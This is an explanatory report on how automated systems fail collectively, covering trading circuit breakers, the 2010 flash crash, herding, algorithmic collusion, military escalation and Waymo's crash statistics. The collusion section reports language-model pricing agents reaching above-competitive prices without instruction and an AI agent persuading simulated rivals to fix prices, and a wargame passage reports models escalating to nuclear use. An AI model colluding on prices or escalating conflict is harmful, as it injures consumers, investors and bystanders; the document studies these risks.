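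On 24 August 2015 American shares opened sharply lower after heavy falls in China, and the second rule produced 1,278 halts in 471 shares and funds. Most were in exchange-traded funds, which hold a basket of shares but trade like a single share. Trading firms normally keep a fund's price close to the value of its basket by buying whichever is cheaper and selling the other, but they can't do that if part of the basket isn't trading.

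Suppose a fund holds shares worth $100 at the latest prices, but 30% of that value is in shares that are halted and may have fallen by as much as a fifth. The holdings could then be worth anything from $94 to $100. A cautious firm bids less than $94 or doesn't bid. Investors' automatic sell orders then meet very few buyers, the fund's price falls to its own limit, and trading in the fund halts too. One fund that held the S&P 500 companies in equal amounts briefly fell by more than 40%, far more than the companies' shares did.

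The market-wide breaker did not act, partly because its trigger relied on an index that still counted many late-opening shares at Friday's closing prices. Minutes after the opening, the largest fund that tracks the index had fallen nearly 8%, while the index showed a fall of a little over 5%. Exchanges later changed how a halted share reopens, and they now extend the pause and widen the permitted price range step by step until buy and sell orders can be matched.

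A circuit breaker can encourage the selling it is meant to calm. In January 2016 China introduced one that paused trading after a 5% fall and closed the market at 7%. Once the first limit was reached, investors had reason to sell before the second stopped them from selling. The market closed early on 4 January and again on 7 January, less than half an hour after it opened, and the regulator dropped the rule that night. The limits were probably too close together, since they were two percentage points apart and the American ones are six or seven apart.

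### Which defaults are safe, and who can trigger them

| Machine | Default when something goes wrong | Who or what can trigger it | Main cost of stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxi | Stop, preferably out of traffic | The car or remote staff | Blocked roads, stranded passengers |
| Loitering munition with a working link | Abandon the attack | Operator or timer | The target escapes, or a live warhead is left behind |
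| Drone with a target lock and no link | Finish the attack | Nobody | Not applicable |
| Ship's anti-missile gun | Hold fire | Crew | The ship is exposed |
| Trading algorithm | Cancel orders and send no more | Its own limits, the firm, its broker or the exchange | An unfinished position |
| Stock market | Pause trading | A price rule | Nobody can sell, and related prices become unreliable |

Stopping by default is safest in trading, so a firm can give several people the switch and tell them to use it freely. A needless stop usually costs an amount of money that the firm can calculate. On the road, whether a car should stop by default depends on where it is and how many other cars are stopping, and the people harmed by a stop, such as a patient in a delayed ambulance, have no say in it.

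Outsiders can abuse any default that they can trigger. In 2023 activists in San Francisco immobilised driverless cars by putting traffic cones on their bonnets. The cars stopped because they could not distinguish a prank from a hazard. Making them harder for activists to stop would also have made them harder for police officers to stop. California addresses this problem by identifying who is asking. Since 2026 it has required companies to give emergency officials a dedicated telephone line and a way to move a car themselves. Armies can similarly authenticate an abort command, but authentication does not help if the enemy has jammed the channel that carries the command.

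## What happens when many machines act at once

Order limits, supervisors and kill switches usually apply to one machine or one firm at a time. A group of machines can cause harm even if each stays within its limits, as may have happened in Wuhan when about 100 of Baidu's taxis stopped on the roads at the same time. Trading provides the best evidence, because thousands of programs trade in the same markets, and exchanges record every order.

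The harm can arise in three ways. Programs that sell when prices fall can push prices down further. Programs built on similar models can make the same mistake at the same moment. Programs that learn from experience can learn to compete less with each other, at the expense of everyone else in the market.

### How selling feeds on itself

Suppose 100 funds each use a program that sells $10 million of shares for every 1% fall in the market, up to a limit of $200 million. Together they sell $1 billion for every 1% fall. If sales of $2 billion lower the market by 1%, bad news that causes a 1% fall leads to sales that cause another 0.5%, then 0.25%, and so on. The total fall is

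1% + 0.5% + 0.25% + … = 1% ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 2%.

More generally, the loop multiplies the first fall by 1 ÷ (1 − g), where g is the further fall that each 1% fall causes. The value of g depends on how much other investors are willing to buy, and buyers often withdraw when prices move fast.

| Sales that lower the market by 1% | g | Total fall after a first fall of 1% | Sales by each fund |
|---|---|---|---|
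| $2 billion | 0.5 | 2% | $20 million |
| $1.25 billion | 0.8 | 5% | $50 million |
| $1.11 billion | 0.9 | 10% | $100 million |
| $1 billion or less | 1 or more | Continues until the funds reach their limits or new buyers arrive | Up to $200 million |

In the first three rows, no fund uses more than half of its limit, so halving every limit would change nothing. A risk manager who tested one fund's program would find no fault in it and could not calculate g without knowing what the other 99 programs do.

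Such loops can form without AI. The British government bond market kept functioning after war broke out in the Middle East, but the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (July 2026) found that hedge funds amplified moves in yields by cutting positions they had financed with borrowed money.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

The best-documented selling loop took place on 6 May 2010. American share indices had already lost more than 4% that day when they fell another 5% to 6% within minutes, then recovered almost as quickly. The SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American futures markets, reconstructed the crash in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*:

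- At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, which are futures on the S&P 500 index, to protect its shareholdings against a fall. The contracts were worth about $4.1 billion. Its program aimed to sell 9% of the number of contracts that the whole market had traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time.
- High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second and hold little for long, bought many of the first contracts. They built up a holding of about 3,300, and between 2:41 and 2:44 they sold about 2,000 of these.
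- In 14 seconds from 2:45:13, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts, largely passing them back and forth, but increased their combined holding by only about 200.
- At 2:45:28 the exchange's software paused E-mini trading for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed, then began to recover.

The fund's program based its sales on trading volume, on the assumption that higher volume meant the market could absorb more. But volume also rises when the same few firms resell the same contracts to each other. If 20,000 contracts trade in one minute, a 9% target means selling 1,800 in the next. If rapid reselling doubles the volume to 40,000, the program sells 3,600, even though no new investor is buying. An earlier sale of the same size had taken the company more than five hours. The program, keeping to its 9% target as designed, finished this one in about 20 minutes.

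The crash then spread to individual shares. Many trading firms' systems paused automatically because prices had moved so far. This was a sensible precaution for each firm, but together the pauses removed most of the buyers. The only bids left for some sell orders were placeholders that nobody had expected to trade at, and shares in a few well-known companies sold for a cent. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from those just before the crash.

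#### Who was to blame

In *The Flash Crash* (2017), Andrei Kirilenko and colleagues found that 16 high-frequency trading accounts traded in much the same way while prices were collapsing as they had on calmer days. They used records of every E-mini trade on the day of the crash and the three days before it. They were testing two common claims about high-frequency traders, that they caused the crash and that they abandoned the market when buyers were scarce.

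These traders never held more than a few thousand contracts, so they could not have absorbed 75,000. They also regularly bought or sold the last contracts available at one price just before the market moved to the next. This normally does little harm, but it added to the volatility when a very large seller was pushing prices down. The paper agrees with the official report that the large sale put the market under pressure, but gives little support to the idea that high-frequency programs had malfunctioned or withdrawn from the market.

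The exchange's owner, CME Group, also objected to blaming the fund company. It said the company's contracts were only 1.3% of the day's E-mini volume, and that the company sold more than half of them while prices were recovering. In 2015, American prosecutors named another suspect, Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in west London. He had placed large sell orders that he meant to cancel, and he later pleaded guilty to market manipulation. But he had switched off his order program shortly before the steepest part of the fall.

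Each of these explanations may be partly right. A loop needs a trigger, a rule that turns falling prices or rising volume into more sales, and too few buyers. Removing any one of these three conditions might have prevented the crash, so looking for a single machine that caused it makes little sense.

### Herding through similar models

Selling loops can arise among programs with different designs, but herding, in which traders make the same choice at the same time, is more likely when the programs are alike. Suppose 100 firms use AI trading agents, and each agent has a 1% chance per day of misreading the news and selling everything. If the errors are independent, an average of one agent sells each day, which barely affects the market, and the chance of 20 selling on the same day is practically zero. If all 100 agents run on the same model and read the same news, the average is still one a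 day, but they all sell together on one day in 100.

In August 2007, a group of American hedge funds that picked shares with similar mathematical methods lost heavily within a few days. Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo concluded that at least one large fund had probably sold its holdings in a hurry, which lowered the value of the other funds' similar holdings and forced some of them to sell too.

A few companies supply most of the leading language models, so agents at rival firms may have more in common than those hedge funds did. Firms would still give them different instructions and data, but nobody yet knows how much that would make their decisions differ. Early experimental results are mixed. *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) put language models into a laboratory market in which people reliably produce price bubbles and crashes. The models mostly traded close to the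 asset's true value, and any bubbles were small, but their strategies varied less than people's. A market of such agents might be calmer on ordinary days but more likely to move all at once when something misled the agents.

Another difficulty, which Lopez Lira describes in *Can large language models trade*, is that language-model trading has no clear rules or objective function, unlike classic algorithmic trading. The risk managers of the 100 funds in the earlier example could have read in their own programs that a 1% fall triggers $10 million of sales. With a language model, they would have to find the trigger by testing, and might miss it.

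In June 2026 the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, launched *Project Logos* (2026) with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank to try to measure the danger. Language models will manage portfolios in a simulated market, and researchers will compare their choices with those of rule-based programs. According to the BIS, the researchers also plan to test what causes the models to act alike, whether stress amplifies this and which interventions change it. They can vary one feature at a time in the simulation, which nobody can do in a real market, but the results will depend on how closely the simulated agents resemble the ones firms eventually use.

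### How algorithms learn to collude

Firms collude when they keep prices high together instead of undercutting each other. People usually need to talk to arrange this, and competition authorities look for evidence of the conversation. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Emilio Calvano and colleagues, 2020) showed that simple learning programs can reach a similar result without communicating.

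They simulated two firms that sell similar products and repeatedly choose one of 15 prices. Each firm's program remembers the last price that each firm charged, so it can face 15 × 15 = 225 situations. It keeps a score for every price in every situation, 3,375 in all, which estimates the profit that price will bring in the long run. After each round it updates the score of the price it has just charged:

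new score = (1 − α) × old score + α × (profit this round + δ × best score in the next situation).

Here α sets how fast the program learns, and δ, which was 0.95, sets how much weight it gives future profit. The method is called Q-learning. At first the program often picks prices at random to test them, but it does so less over time, and eventually it almost always charges the price with the highest score.

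On a scale where 0% is the profit firms would make under ordinary competition and 100% is a monopoly's profit, the programs typically reached 70% to 90%. To find out why, the researchers forced one program to cut its price. The other cut its price in response, and then both gradually returned to the old high level. The first program therefore lost more in later rounds than it initially gained from the cut. Nobody had written this punishment into the code. With four firms, the programs still averaged 56%.

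#### The same problem in a financial market

Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji applied this method to trading in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (2025). In their model, a few speculators know something about an asset's true value. They trade repeatedly alongside "noise traders", who buy and sell for unrelated reasons, and a market maker sets the price in response to the orders. The speculators would make the most money as a group if they all traded cautiously, because large orders quickly move the price to the asset's true value.

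Invented figures make the temptation clear. Suppose a share trades at $50 but two speculators know it is worth $51, and every 100 shares they buy raise the price by two cents. Each can place a small order for 1,200 shares or a large one for 1,700:

| Orders | Price | Profit |
|---|---|---|
| Both small | $50.48 | $624 each |
| One large, one small | $50.58 | $714 for the large order, $504 for the small one |
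| Both large | $50.68 | $544 each |

In a single round, a speculator earns more by placing a large order, whatever the other speculator does. But Dou and colleagues found two ways that Q-learning programs came to trade cautiously when they traded with each other repeatedly.

One route is for a program to punish a rival that trades too much. The program can't detect the rival's order directly, but it has the price. If the price is $50.58 when two small orders would have produced $50.48, the rival has probably placed a larger order. The program then trades aggressively for a while, which lowers profits for both. This works only when noise traders have little effect on the price. If their orders often move it by ten cents, the program can't distinguish a rival's large order from noise trading.

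The other route is a shared flaw in learning, which works even when there is a lot of noise. Profits on large orders swing widely. If a large order loses money through bad luck, the program lowers its score for large orders and may never try one again. If a large order makes money through good luck, the program repeats it and later results correct the score, so only bad luck has a lasting effect. Programs with the same flaw all drift towards small orders without punishing one another. Dou and colleagues call the punishment route "artificial intelligence" and the flawed learning "artificial stupidity".

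The speculators earned more by either route than they would have under competition, and prices reflected less of what they knew. In the example, two small orders leave the share 52 cents below its true value, and two large orders leave it 32 cents below. Investors who sell at the lower price bear the cost. An investigator who looked only for retaliation between programs would miss the second route.

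#### Doubts about the simulations

In a typical experiment by Calvano and colleagues, the programs needed about 850,000 rounds to settle on a strategy. That would take about ten days for a program that acts once a second, but more than 2,300 years for a shop that changes its prices daily. Firms could train programs in a simulator first, but a program that has learned to cooperate with a simulated rival may not cooperate with a real one.

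The simulated markets were also far simpler than real ones. A few near-identical programs faced the same conditions for hundreds of thousands of rounds, with no new competitors and usually no changes in demand. Ibrahim Abada and Xavier Lambin argued in 2023 that high prices in such experiments may come from programs that stop exploring too early. That would resemble the flawed learning in the trading model, and better design might fix it. *Algorithmic collusion* (2021), a critical review of the evidence, cautions against assuming that people can't follow the strategies algorithms learn. An experiment with only algorithms can't show whether they are more likely than people to collude.

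The best evidence of algorithmic collusion outside the laboratory comes from German petrol stations. Stephanie Assad and colleagues found that where two stations competed locally, profit margins rose only if both appeared to have adopted pricing software. They inferred which stations used it from changes in how the stations set prices. No comparable study has shown trading algorithms colluding in a real financial market.

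#### Tests with language models

Language models don't need long training for pricing tasks, because they already encode a good deal of information about business strategy. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024) gave pairs of agents built on GPT-4 much the same pricing task as Calvano and colleagues used. Without instructions to collude, the agents reached prices above the competitive level within 300 rounds. Small changes in the wording of the instructions had a large effect on prices. Prices were higher when the instructions stressed long-term profit and avoiding anything that could harm it than when they mentioned that lower prices usually bring more sales. A firm could therefore choose a harmful instruction without realising it.

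When agents can message each other, some collude openly. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in simulated businesses, reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had persuaded three rival vending machine operators to charge the same prices. Andon Labs had told the agent to make as much money as it could.

Other work suggests that mixed markets are safer. *Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems* (2025) found in a theoretical model that a single human seller among AI agents can destabilise high prices. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) argues that collusion between agents breaks down easily. If so, the risk of collusion is greatest in markets where nearly every participant uses the same kind of agent, which are also the markets most exposed to herding.

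### How far AI trading agents are in use

Ordinary algorithms do most professional trading, but AI trading agents seem to do very little of it. In an October 2026 survey by the Bank of England and the FCA, 46% of respondents to the full questionnaire had deployed agents that could act within defined restrictions, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). Agents had conditional autonomy at 22% of respondents and broad autonomy at only 2%. These figures cover all kinds of financial firms and all their activities, so an agent that sorts customer complaints could count as much as one that trades.

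Evidence on trading itself is patchier. In *Agents of change*, Sarah Breeden (2026), the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, cited a practitioners' review of how firms use AI in markets. She said that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research, but that this "could change quickly". The undated slides by Lopez Lira mention language-model strategies that manage assets of 50 million, which in any major currency is tiny compared with a stock market.

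St. Clair (2026), in *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts*, reported in November that traders expected the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships to keep them in work for a while. Traders know the obstacles better than most outsiders, though their own jobs are at stake. Their argument about relationships is strongest for large or unusual deals that people negotiate with each other, and weaker for electronic exchanges, where programs already trade anonymously.

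### What regulators say

Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, warned in a 2024 speech that trading agents might collude undetected or make markets more volatile, as Global Trading's *Monsters in the deep?* reported. In October 2025, however, he told members of parliament that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets for the time being, according to Les Commons, in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*.

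Parliament's Treasury Committee accused the Bank of England of a "wait-and-see" approach. The Bank disagreed and replied in April 2026 that it was running simulations and working with other countries on how AI agents might affect trading, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026). In its *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (2026), the Bank also said that financial firms had not yet adopted "more advanced forms of AI".

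Breeden went further on 30 June, telling a European Central Bank forum that existing rules "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents" and that keeping a human in the loop for everything agents do was "unlikely to be realistic". Seers (2026) described this as a potential shift, because the Bank of England had insisted for years that its existing frameworks were enough. Breeden's point about human approval is hard to dispute for fast trading, where nobody approves each order now. It matters more for slower decisions, such as how a pension fund divides its money between shares and bonds. A person could easily review those decisions, but firms may prefer not to pay for the review.

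Breeden proposed research into three remedies. Markets could become resilient enough to cope with agents. Designers could write public policy aims, such as avoiding sales that worsen a panic, into agents' goals. Regulators could have safeguards, like circuit breakers or kill switches, that would limit or stop trading across the whole market if faulty AI models caused a collapse.

A switch that stopped only AI agents could, unlike a circuit breaker, act before prices had moved far and leave other traders free to buy. Exchanges would need to know which orders came from agents. EU firms already have to record which algorithm was responsible for an order, but not which language model it relied on. The switch could also worsen a fall in prices if agents were doing most of the buying as well as the selling, because stopping them all would remove buyers, much as firms' automatic pauses did in 2010.

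The summary of the July 2026 stability report treated frontier AI mainly as a source of cyber attacks and operational failures. By November, trading had become more prominent. *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026) reported Hall's warning that autonomous agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of standing offers to buy and sell. According to Business Quarter, the Bank's November report warned that agents at different institutions, reacting to similar information, could move deposits and investments so fast that firms and regulators would have less time to respond, even if every agent worked as intended. The committee thought the use of such agents in systemically important functions was still limited, and wanted safeguards to grow along with the agents' authority.

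American regulators were at an earlier stage. The CFTC scheduled a public forum for 28 October 2026, with one session on how advanced AI might affect derivatives markets and another on whether and how the agency's rules apply when autonomous agents trade on someone's behalf. The agenda proposed no new rule, according to EconoTimes' *CFTC Panel to Discuss Oversight of Autonomous-Agent Trading* (2026).

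The traders and the central bankers both think that agents currently make few trading decisions on their own. They disagree mainly about how long that will last. Even if the traders are right, the Bank has reason to prepare early, because a safeguard that depends on labelling agents' orders would take years to agree on and build.

### Escalation between automated forces

In the military version of a selling loop, each side's machines treat the other's response as a new attack. Suppose a patrol drone strays close to a warship, and the ship's defences shoot it down. A battery on the drone's side automatically fires at the source of the shot, and the ship's escorts automatically fire at the battery. Every machine has followed its rules, and the two countries may be at war before either government hears about the drone. Paul Scharre, who led the drafting of the Pentagon's original directive on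 autonomous weapons, has called this a "flash war", after the flash crash.

As with the funds, the outcome depends on how strongly each response provokes the next. A Phalanx gun that destroys an incoming missile gives the other side little new to respond to, because it doesn't fire at whoever launched the missile. A system that automatically fires back at the launcher could keep a clash going. Commanders can't calculate the combined effect beforehand, because each side keeps its firing rules secret. No exchange can pause both sides for five seconds, and nobody can cancel the results afterwards.

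The evidence that this would happen comes mostly from wargames. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, describes a wargame set in East Asia in which the speed of autonomous systems led to unintended escalation. The players were experts who knew that nobody would die, and a single game can show that an outcome is possible but not how likely it is.

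In 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five language models play the leaders of eight invented countries. All five models escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases some used nuclear weapons. Those models are well out of date, and they were choosing national policy in a text simulation, which is very different from controlling a gun or a missile battery.

There is no publicly known, confirmed case of opposing automated weapons escalating a clash by themselves. Such escalation may be rare because most automatic weapons in service only intercept incoming threats. Another possible reason is that few forces have yet faced each other with machines free to return fire.

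## What the records of use show

Nobody publishes a count of how often automated weapons fire, or at what. Records for driverless cars are much better, at least in the United States, where companies must report crashes to the federal government. Records for trading fall between the two, because exchanges record every order but seldom let outsiders see the full data. The comparison between machines and people is therefore clearest for driving, where it mostly covers one company's cars.

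### Waymo's crash figures

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo compares their crashes, whoever was at fault, with those that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places:

| Crashes involving | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
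| An airbag deploying in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

The last row amounts to about three crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. Among crashes with other vehicles, the advantage is greatest at junctions, where Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes and the human benchmark is 404. It is smallest for front-to-rear crashes, where Waymo's cars had 88 and the benchmark is 169, probably because a car can do little to avoid being hit from behind.

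### How the human benchmark works

A crash has to mean the same thing on both sides of the comparison. Companies have had to report contacts so light that most drivers would never mention them to the police. In 41% of Waymo's reported collisions with vehicles or objects, the impact changed no vehicle's speed by as much as one mile an hour. The main comparison therefore leaves out minor damage. Waymo builds the benchmark in four steps:

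1. It takes police crash records and mileage estimates for the counties where it operates, and keeps only passenger vehicles on ordinary streets. It leaves out freeways, where its cars have driven too few miles for a statistical comparison, so the figures give no evidence about the freeway driving that California banned in November 2026.
2. It gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, because dense districts have more crashes per mile.
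3. It raises the figure for injury crashes, because drivers fail to report about 32% of them to the police. If the police recorded 68, the benchmark assumes 100.
4. It counts vehicles, not crashes. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. Waymo's record counts each of its own cars, so the benchmark must do the same.

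Without the third step, the human benchmark for injury crashes would fall from 3.77 to about 2.56 per million miles, and Waymo's rate would still be 74% lower. Location affects the comparison more. The benchmark is 6.71 in San Francisco and 2.49 in Los Angeles, while Waymo's rates are 0.67 and 0.86. Waymo's reductions of 90% and 65% in the two cities therefore differ mainly because the human rates differ.

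### Checks by insurers and outside researchers

Insurance claims give a rough measure of fault, because a liability claim usually succeeds only against the party responsible. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, studied 25 million driverless miles and found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than for human drivers. Newer cars with better safety equipment could explain some of the difference, so the researchers also compared Waymo only with cars from model years 2018 to 2021, and found reductions of 86% and 90%. The 92% injury figure is based on two claims, compared with about 26 expected for human drivers.

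The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, has made a more independent check. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, read companies' descriptions of 736 crashes from 2021 to 2024 and judged that a reasonable person would have reported only 22% of them to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas. Waymo's rate was 68% lower (95% confidence interval 60% to 75%), and its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower.

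The two analyses use very different benchmarks. For the San Francisco area, Teoh and colleagues put the human rate of injury crashes at 1.27 per million miles, less than a fifth of the human rate in Waymo's analysis. They covered the whole urban area, didn't weight it towards the streets where Waymo drives most, and didn't add unreported crashes. In a deliberately harsh test that compares their low human rate with Waymo's own, broader count of its injury crashes in San Francisco, Waymo's rate is still 47% lower. It is therefore hard to find a benchmark that makes Waymo's cars look worse than average drivers at avoiding injuries, but the size of their advantage depends a good deal on the benchmark.

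Small samples can mislead in either direction. The IIHS researchers found that Waymo's crash rate in Austin was 3% higher than the human rate, but that result came from two crashes.

### Objections to the comparison

Waymo's employees wrote most of the studies behind its figures. The company points out that journals have peer-reviewed the methods and that anyone can download the data, including a list of the crashes it counted. The mileage is harder to check because anyone studying it has to use Waymo's own figures, as the IIHS researchers did.

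About half of the Waymo cars in the IIHS sample of crashes were empty, which lowers the injury rate because there were fewer people to hurt. That can't explain the result for airbags, which deploy whether or not anyone is in the car. Robotaxis could also add traffic, but at the crash rates in Waymo's analysis, its cars would have to drive more than five miles for every human-driven mile they replaced before injury crashes increased.

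The average driver is also an easier standard than the careful and competent driver Britain has chosen. Waymo replies that it wants to measure its effect on the roads as they are, and that nobody has reliable figures for how many miles sober and attentive people drive. Taxi drivers might be a better comparison. According to Miller (2026), who disputes the finding, a group called Impact NYC reported that Waymo had fewer injury crashes than New York's for-hire vehicles but a significantly higher rate of crashes with serious injuries or deaths. Waymo counts about one such crash per 90 million miles. New York's for-hire drivers could have a lower rate only if their serious injuries and deaths together were rarer than deaths alone are on American roads, so the group probably counted serious crashes differently.

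Zipper (2026) argues in *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* that even if robotaxis prove less dangerous, there are many better ways to prevent fatal crashes. That is an argument about priorities, and cities can pursue robotaxis and other safety measures at the same time. Koopman, the Carnegie Mellon engineer, calls Waymo's claims overstated and expects it to take years to learn the net effect of robotaxis on safety at scale. Until then, he thinks the public will judge them one incident at a time. He also notes that Waymo's results don't apply to other companies.

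#### Harm that never becomes a Waymo crash

Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48, another vehicle hit a Waymo from behind. A moving Waymo hit someone and plausibly shared the blame in only one crash. Most of the evidence came from Waymo's own descriptions, but the pattern fits the insurance claims.

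The cars' more serious mistakes involved stopping in the wrong place. In October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo that was not cleared for freeways onto US 101 near the Golden Gate Bridge, where it stopped in the right-hand lane. An SUV tried to pass it and collided with a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Two people in the truck complained of back pain. Waymo's comparison counts only crashes on ordinary streets in which something touches its car, so it excludes this freeway crash, in which nothing touched the Waymo.

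Federal crash data also omit most delays. *Waymo 170 million miles safety crashes injuries* points out that the data would rarely include a case like the Waymo that blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin in March 2026. An 82% reduction in injury crashes probably outweighs many blocked ambulances, but nobody can check this without a count of the delays and their consequences.

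### How many miles a claim about deaths needs

Deaths are so rare that even a very safe fleet needs an enormous record to demonstrate it. In 2016 Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, calculated how large. If deaths occur at a rate of r per mile, the chance of seeing none in n miles is e^(−rn). To show with 95% confidence that the true rate is below r, that chance must be no more than 5%. The American rate in 2013 was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so a fleet would need

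n = −ln(0.05) ÷ r = 2.996 ÷ 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

without a single death. A test fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour, would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies could not prove their cars safe by test driving before they released them. Waymo's experience bears this out, since it came close to 275 million miles only by carrying the public.

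Waymo's record is now almost as large as it needs to be, but it includes deaths. In January 2025 a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed a man in another car. In September 2025, according to Understanding AI, a motorcyclist hit a Waymo from behind as it pulled into a car park, landed in front of another car and died in hospital. Waymo's cars don't appear to have caused either death, but both count under a benchmark that ignores fault.

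Each death raises the required mileage. The table gives this mileage for two benchmarks, the national death rate and a local one. For the local benchmark, Teoh and colleagues counted 4,895 drivers in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles on ordinary roads in and around Waymo's cities, or about 2.2 per 100 million miles. The local benchmark is the fairer comparison because it includes every vehicle in a fatal crash, as Waymo's record does.

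| Fatal crashes in the record | Miles needed, national rate of 1.09 | Miles needed, local rate of 2.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million | 136 million |
| 1 | 435 million | 216 million |
| 2 | 578 million | 286 million |
| 3 | 711 million | 352 million |

With two fatal crashes, Waymo's 271.3 million miles fall just short of the 286 million needed to show that its cars are in fewer fatal crashes than local drivers. A third fatal crash came in August 2026, after the data end, when a car in Dallas struck a man and knocked him into a Waymo (CBS News, *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo*, 2026). That raises the requirement to 352 million miles, which Waymo would have passed around the end of November at its early 2026 pace of about 17 million miles a month. If there were no further deaths, Waymo may now be able to show the difference, but it has not published such a result.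 It says it has too few miles for a separate comparison of deaths. The 95% reduction in serious crashes doesn't establish that fatal crashes are also rarer, because a machine could prevent most injuries and still fail badly on rare occasions.

Showing how much safer the cars are takes more driving. If their true death rate were 20% below the national one, a study of 5 billion miles would have only an even chance of detecting the difference, and raising that chance to 80% would take 11 billion miles. For an 80% improvement, the same formula gives 177 million miles, which is too low because even a record without deaths needs 275 million. The formula uses an approximation that works well only when there are many events. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) was written to correct this weakness.

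In December 2025, Koopman called the RAND paper dated because later work had explored the limits of such calculations. Ladkin (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, replied that neither its questions nor its arithmetic was dated. The arithmetic holds, but it assumes a constant death rate, and Waymo's 271.3 million miles were driven on many versions of its software. An update that made the cars worse in some rare situation could take years to show up in the death rate.

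### What other driverless services disclose

| Service | Crashes | Driverless mileage |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Federal reports, mostly with a description | Published by city |
| Zoox | Federal reports, mostly with a description | Little or none |
| Tesla, in Austin | Federal reports with the description blacked out | Not published in a form that allows the same comparison |
| Baidu's Apollo Go | No public data from the government | Company total, over 118 million miles by February 2026 |

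Tesla reported two injury crashes in July 2025 and none from August to mid-March 2026. Understanding AI found it hard to conclude anything more, because Tesla redacts almost all the important details. Tesla also publishes crash rates for customers who use Full Self-Driving (Supervised), but those rates cover the machine and an attentive driver together. A system that makes frequent mistakes could still have a good record if drivers catch most of them.

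Apollo Go has driven far enough for a useful study of injuries, but outsiders have no crash data to compare with the mileage. Steven Shladover, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told Understanding AI that Chinese censors remove posts that show driverless cars crashing or having problems. Good results in Phoenix are not evidence of how safe driverless cars are in Wuhan, where the cars, software and roads are different.

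Even the American data take a lot of work to use. IIHS researchers found that 1,692 federal records described only 977 separate incidents. They want regulators to require every company to report its mileage by month and location, so that anyone could do the analysis for Tesla or Zoox that is now possible only for Waymo.

### Whether algorithms made markets better

No person could quote prices as fast as a trading program does, so researchers compare markets that have more algorithmic trading with markets that have less. They usually measure liquidity, which is how cheaply and easily people can trade. A simple correlation between algorithmic trading and liquidity would be misleading, because algorithms may be used more for shares that are already cheap to trade.

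Terrence Hendershott, Charles Jones and Albert Menkveld avoided this problem in *Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?* (2011). In 2003 the New York Stock Exchange began to automatically update its best prices, which clerks had previously updated by hand. Algorithms benefited from the faster feedback much more than people did. The exchange introduced the change for six large companies' shares in January, for more than 200 others over the next two months and for the rest in May, so the researchers could compare shares that had the new system with shares that didn't yet have it. They estimated the amount of algorithmic trading from the number of electronic messages per $100 of trades.

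One study found that more algorithmic trading narrowed the gap between buying and selling prices for large companies' shares and made quotes reflect new information sooner. The results for smaller companies were unclear. The firms that posted the quotes also earned more for a while, so they did not immediately pass on all of the savings. The study measured average trading costs in a fairly calm period, so it can't show what algorithms do in a panic like the 2010 flash crash.

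#### The cost of races between machines

*Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (2022), by Matteo Aquilina, Eric Budish and Peter O'Neill, measures a cost of fast trading. When news makes a quote out of date, some firms race to trade at the old price while the firm that posted the quote races to cancel it. Ordinary market data show only the winner, so the researchers obtained the London Stock Exchange's messages for 43 days in 2015, which include the failed attempts.

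The study found that trading firms raced each other about once a minute in each share in the FTSE 100, an index of large British companies. Races most often lasted five to ten millionths of a second. They made up about 20% of trading volume, and six firms accounted for more than 80% of the wins and losses. The average prize was just over half of the smallest permitted price step, but together the races cost investors about £5 for every £100,000 traded. Ending them would make trading about 17% cheaper by the study's measure. The study estimates that about $5 billion a year is at stake in the world's stock markets, although that figure extrapolates from about two months of trading on one exchange.

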